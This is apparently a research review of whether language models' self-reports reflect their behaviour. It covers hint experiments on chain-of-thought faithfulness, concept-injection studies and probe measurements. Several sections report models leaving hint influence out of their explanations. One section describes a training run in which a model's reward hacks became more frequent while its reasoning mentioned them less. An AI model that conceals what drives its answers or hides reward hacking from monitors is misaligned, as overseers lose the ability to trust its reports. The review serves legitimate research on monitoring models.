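A model fine-tuned to take risks can name the trait without working out how often it would take a risk in each of 30 situations, if the same internal shift affects both its choices and the words it uses about itself. Fine-tuning also makes the model unusual, so a general description of AI assistants would be wrong about it. A correct answer is therefore better evidence that the report depends on this model's weights. This advantage is strongest for the random preferences used by Plunkett and colleagues.

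Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four models to see whether learning to predict single answers also helped the models report their behaviour across many situations. Llama's accuracy at predicting single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, while the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations went from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models showed much the same pattern. To predict a single answer, a model needs only information that it computes anyway when it reads the prompt. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can connect this information to the report, whereas no single step of computation represents a rate across many situations. The results confirm that models can learn to predict single answers, but not that they do it better than a second model would.

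The explanation is incomplete, because the questions with exact items also asked about one item at a time and still showed no advantage for "you". Most models in that comparison had not been trained to predict their own behaviour, and Binder and colleagues' models were also poor at this before training. Many of the items also depended on how the model would respond to pressure in a later turn, and predicting sycophancy was one of the tasks on which Binder and colleagues' trained models did no better than a second model.

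### Public text and the missing subject

Zakharova argues that language models do not introspect even when their reports are accurate. Zakharova's target is a "lightweight" definition, under which a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states and can use those representations to control its behaviour.

When people notice a feeling by introspection, it seems they cannot be wrong about whose it is, even if they misjudge what they are feeling. Nobody who notices hunger this way wonders whether it is someone else's. Philosophers call this *immunity to error through misidentification*. A model that judges its temperature from its own text lacks this immunity, because the text is public and could have come from any model. Zakharova compares this to someone who rereads a muddled paragraph they wrote about elephants and concludes that the writer was anxious. They may be right,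 but they are using a method that any reader could apply to any writer's paragraph.

This is a good objection to the temperature experiment, and it fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models mostly describe AI assistants in general. But experiments can test whether every self-report relies on public text. GPT-4o was given the same kind of examples of Llama's behaviour as Llama was, and still predicted that behaviour less well than Llama did. Even if Llama did better only because it resembles itself, it was using something that the examples did not contain.

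However, a model can use private information and still attach it to the wrong subject. Blandfort and Pawar showed models a set of factual questions and asked them to predict how well another, named model would do. The predictions matched the predicting model's own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Reading the questions apparently engages the model's own knowledge, which then affects its answer whichever model the question is about. This looks like misidentification, but the result comes from the development data, and a related advantage found in that data later failed to hold up.

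Zakharova also argues that introspection requires a subject that persists over time, and that a chat history reread at each step is not one. This matters for whether a model has self-knowledge in the philosophical sense, but less for predicting its behaviour. The weights persist between conversations, and a self-report can describe the tendencies they produce whether or not the model is such a subject.

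A third objection is that many systems monitor themselves without introspecting. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeds a threshold. The rule could be highly reliable and would have direct access to the model's internal state, but it would not represent that state as its own. They therefore ask for evidence of a separate mechanism that represents the model's other states, and accurate reports alone cannot provide that evidence. An auditor could still use such a rule as they would any other reliable instrument.

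## Self-reports of what the prompt is doing

A user can ask a model which part of the context led to its answer. The text is still in the context, so the model can quote a likely cue word for word. But knowing that the cue affected the answer requires knowing what the answer would have been without it, and the context contains only the answer the model gave. People have much the same difficulty explaining their own choices.

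### Plausible theories

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments on how people explain their own behaviour. In one, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it mattered when the experimenters suggested it. In another, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later named a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the rate at which students gave the related answer (here "Tide"), from 10% to 20%. The students could still recite the pairs, but they explained their answers with remarks like "My mother uses Tide".

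Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice with a plausible theory of why anyone would make it. People who had only heard about the situation offered much the same explanations as those who had been in it. On this view, a report can still be right if the theory happens to fit the case.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller raised the main objection in 1978. The experimenters discovered these effects by comparing groups, but each participant saw only one version of the task and could not make that comparison. If 20% of students say "Tide" after the word pair and 10% say it without, about half of those who said it after the pair would have done so anyway. For them, "My mother uses Tide" may be the correct explanation. The shoppers' denials are harder to excuse, although Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people looked from left to right and held off choosing until the end. A shopper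 with that habit could truthfully say that being on the right did not make a pair attractive.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thinking more accurately when they think aloud during a task than when asked for reasons afterwards. Many language models now think aloud by default, writing reasoning before the answer.

### The hint experiment

To test whether a model reports a cue's influence, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again in a new conversation with a hint pointing to one of the options. They keep the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option and count how often the model's explanation mentions the hint.

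Miles Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they put biasing features into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or a pattern in the position of the correct options. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

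Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of switched answers. Among the hint types, rates were lowest for appeals to consistency (35.5%) and suggestions from the user (53.9%). A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The exact percentages depend heavily on how the explanations are graded, though. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 explanations gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for suggestions from the user, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

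How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the hint's effect. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A harmful hint gives the model something to comment on because it conflicts with the model's own working, while a helpful hint agrees with that working and can go unmentioned.

### A worked example

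Suppose researchers plant a wrong answer in 100 questions for each of two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the planted option without the hint | 8 | 8 |
| Chose it with the hint | 90 | 20 |
| Chose it with the hint and did not mention the hint | 18 | 18 |

Model A left out the hint in 18 of 90 cases (20%), and model B in 18 of 20 (90%). But each model also chose the planted option 8 times without any hint, so the hint probably didn't cause about 8 of each model's answers in the second row. That leaves about 82 answers that the hint caused for model A and 12 for model B. If the explanations for the other 8 correctly leave out the hint, each model failed to mention it in 10 of the answers it caused, and the corrected rates are 12% and 83%.

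Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, report a measure that combines the two quantities:

Δ = (share of questions where the model follows the hint without mentioning it) − (share where it picks that option with no hint)

Here Δ is 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10 for both models. But a reader of the explanations would catch most of the cases where the hint influenced model A and very few of those where it influenced model B. Dhoot and colleagues therefore also report separately how often a model follows hints and how often its explanations omit them.

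The study tested 11 models, each on 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer correctly. The hint was a wrong answer in a block of metadata next to the question. Every model followed the hint more often than chance, and Δ ranged from 0.03 for two open models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. How often a model follows a hint is a poor guide to how often it leaves the hint out of its report. Gemini 3 Flash followed the hint most often but was in the middle of the group for leaving it out, while GPT-5.5 left it out most often but followed it only moderately often.

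### Hints that take work to follow

A model can copy an answer from a hint in metadata without writing anything about it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google argued in 2025 that if following the hint takes several steps of calculation, and the model cannot do them in one pass, it has to write them down, which makes the hint's influence visible.

Dhoot and colleagues checked this on their wider set of models, using hints such as "(X + D) mod 4", where each letter stands for a number and the remainder gives the option. For most models, the rate at which they followed a hint without mentioning it dropped almost to the level seen with no hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed these hints often, but almost always mentioned them. Δ stayed at 0.05 for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-32B. It was 0.17 for Qwen3.5-122B, which had received a different type of hint.

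Dhoot and colleagues point out two possible explanations for the result. The models may have been unable to work out the hint silently, or they may have been less willing to act on it once they had to spell it out. Some evidence favours the view that models mention hints out of a habit of openness rather than necessity. Across five types of complex hint, no model followed the hint without mentioning it in more than 30% of cases, even where it could solve the hint without writing anything. Further training could remove such a habit, so it is less secure than a limit on what the model can compute.

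### Mentioning a cue and reporting its effect

An explanation can mention a hint without saying how it affected the answer. Dhoot and colleagues studied the open model OLMo 3 at four stages of training, using hints that planted an answer in metadata. After supervised fine-tuning, the model often worked out the right answer, noticed that the metadata disagreed, and wrote that it would go with the metadata. After the next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, it tended to rework its argument until it reached the planted answer, then present the result as its own. At the final stage, 76% of the explanations that a judging model had classed as concealing the hint still mentioned the metadata. The judge may have misclassified some of these, since its instructions listed mentioning the metadata as one sign of acknowledging the hint.

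Whether a model appears to report an influence also depends on whether people read its reasoning or only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the final answer did not. The final answer mentioned the hint in 37% of cases where the reasoning had done so, and in 4% of cases where it had not. A user who sees only the answer would therefore miss most of these influences. The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports, because the study counts keywords, which show that the hint came up in the reasoning but not that the model knew it had been decisive.

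*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter criterion, counting an influence as reported only if the reasoning states a decision to fit the answer to it. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and the context reveals the user's politics, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. The context either summarises the preference plainly or contains raw material from which the model has to infer it.

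All 15 open-weight models stated the decision less often when the information came through a tool than when the same wording appeared in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. This matters for agents, which receive much of their context through tools. All 15 models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference.

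The rates are harder to interpret. Overall, between 43 and 58% of answers matched the preference in the context, but each scenario appears with both preferences, so a model that picked sides at random would match about half the time. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model had taken a firm position without the cue, but some of the remaining matches may still be coincidence. In those cases, the model didn't decide to follow the preference, so its reasoning could not have recorded such a decision.

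### Training on the written reasoning

Training a model on what it writes about its own conduct can change the writing without changing the conduct. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a training run in which the grader could see the model's written reasoning, so the training acted directly on that reasoning. The model was using reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended.

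During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 open. By the end there would be 126, with 46 silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only a tenth. A developer who tracked only the wording would have seen a 61% drop and concluded that the model had largely stopped cheating.

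In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning was the cause. It was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and two runs are limited evidence. But the mechanism is simple enough to expect elsewhere. Penalizing the words "I'll hard-code the expected output" makes the model less likely to write them, but affects the hard-coding itself only as far as the two depend on each other.

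Self-reports can also fail to reflect changes in behaviour even when nobody penalises the reports. Young writes that Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints more, the models mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. The training rewarded right answers and gave the models no incentive to explain how they had reached them.

### Concept injection

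In the hint experiment, a model could report correctly by reading the prompt and guessing what would influence a typical model. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* rules this out with concept injection, which changes the model's internal state but not the text.

The researchers represent a concept such as bread by recording the model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. In a new conversation, they tell the model that they may have injected a thought and ask whether it detects one, while adding the bread pattern to the activations at one layer. A response counts as a success only if the model reports an injected thought and identifies it before the word has appeared in its own text, since it could otherwise infer the concept from what it had just written.

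Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The injections did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions that normally get a "no", which is evidence against a general bias toward answering "yes".

In a related experiment, researchers force the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it meant to say that, the model normally calls it an accident. If researchers inject the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the forced word, the model more often says it intended the word, and it also invents a reason why bread came to mind. The model therefore seems to use its earlier internal state to judge whether it meant something, but its explanation is as unreliable as those of Nisbett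 and Wilson's participants.

The model's ability to notice an injected concept depends on the question. When the only question was "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

### How a model detects an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, detect injected concepts. One group of internal features, which the paper calls gates, promotes the answer "no" by default. Another group, in earlier layers, responds to disturbances in many different directions and suppresses the gates. When the disturbance is strong enough, the gates stop promoting "no" and the model reports an injection. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, so a model can detect an injection without being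 able to identify the concept.

Pretraining alone does not produce this circuit. The base version of Gemma reported detecting an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and 42% of trials that did not. In OLMo 3.1, supervised fine-tuning did not help. The ability to detect injections appeared at the next stage, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies, and it appeared with almost any subject matter in those pairs.

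Later training also seems to suppress the ability. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Models may have learned to deny having thoughts, including some they could have reported. A detection rate of 20% therefore reflects both what a model can detect and what its training lets it report.

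These experiments are good evidence that a model can sometimes report a temporary state. The injected pattern is in neither the weights nor the text, so the model cannot get the right answer from general knowledge about AI assistants or from rereading the conversation. Reports of fine-tuned tendencies, by contrast, are about something that stays in the weights.

A model could be good at detecting injected patterns and still fail to detect that a hint in the metadata had changed its answer. An injected pattern does not fit the rest of the model's activations, and the circuit in Gemma appears to respond to that mismatch. A hint is part of the text, so the activations it produces fit the text.

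### When the question changes the state

Questionnaires can shift what a model does later in a conversation, and a single question can also alter the state it is meant to measure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight small and mid-sized models hold 100 conversations of ten turns each. After each turn, they asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation to rate how happy it was from 0 to 9, and did the same for interest, focus and impulsivity. They calculated each rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each, so a model that gave 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4 had a rating of 7.4.

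For comparison, they built a probe for each state, a direction in the activations that separates, say, happy replies from sad ones. They read each probe during the reply before the question, just as the model began its rating, and at the start of the model's next reply in the original conversation, where nobody had asked for a rating.

The rating question shifted the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary reply. Ratings were only weakly related to the probe reading from before the question. Among the cases with a clear positive relation, that earlier reading explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and the later reading explained 13.6%. Over the ten turns, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the probe readings for the same states fell.

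Asking about the length of the last reply shifted the probes just as far, so the shift may come from the switch to answering with a bare number and have little to do with emotion. Even so, the ratings are still a poor guide to the state before the question, which is the one a researcher wants to know about. They were also not specific to the state being rated. A rating was most closely related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, and it changed little when the question was about how the user seemed.

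Pushing the activations along a probe's direction moved the rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, so the models used some information from these directions. They mostly used it as it stood after the question. The largest model had 27 billion weights, so larger ones might do better, although Martorell and Bianchi found no improvement with size in the range they tested.

### One report, several causes

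Even an accurate report does not reveal how the model produced it. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), a workshop paper, argues this by comparing two hypothetical models. The first reads its own internal state and reports joy 70% of the time after a certain prompt. The second could report joy just as often after that prompt without reading its state. If the frequencies of their reports match for every prompt, asking questions cannot distinguish the models. Their reports differ only when someone changes the internal state and keeps the prompt the same.

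The paper also tests three open models by changing the prompt instead. Each model had to predict how it would answer if researchers pushed its activations towards one emotion, such as joy. The prompt included example answers that actually came from pushing it towards another, such as anger. The measure is

pull = S(report, anger answer) − S(report, joy answer)

where S is the overlap in content words, from 0 to 1. A positive value means that the report resembles the wrong emotion more. With no examples, the pull was slightly negative in all three models, between −0.025 and −0.012. With four misleading examples it became positive, from 0.030 in Qwen to 0.114 in Llama. When the models first had to state correctly which emotion the examples came from, the pull was no longer distinguishable from zero.

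These effects are small. Llama's shift is about 14% of the distance between a report that fully matches one emotion and a report that fully matches the other. The experiment is also a poor test of introspection, because the model was never in the state it had to describe and so, unsurprisingly, relied on the examples. The formal argument is stronger than the experiment, and it applies to any benchmark that scores only whether self-reports are accurate.

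Concept injection meets the requirement because it changes the model's internal state while keeping the prompt fixed. The hint experiment does not, because removing the hint changes both the internal state and the text the model can quote. Researchers could separate the two by recording the activations a hint produces and inserting them into a conversation without the hint. If the model then reported that something had pushed it towards option B, that report could not have come from the prompt.
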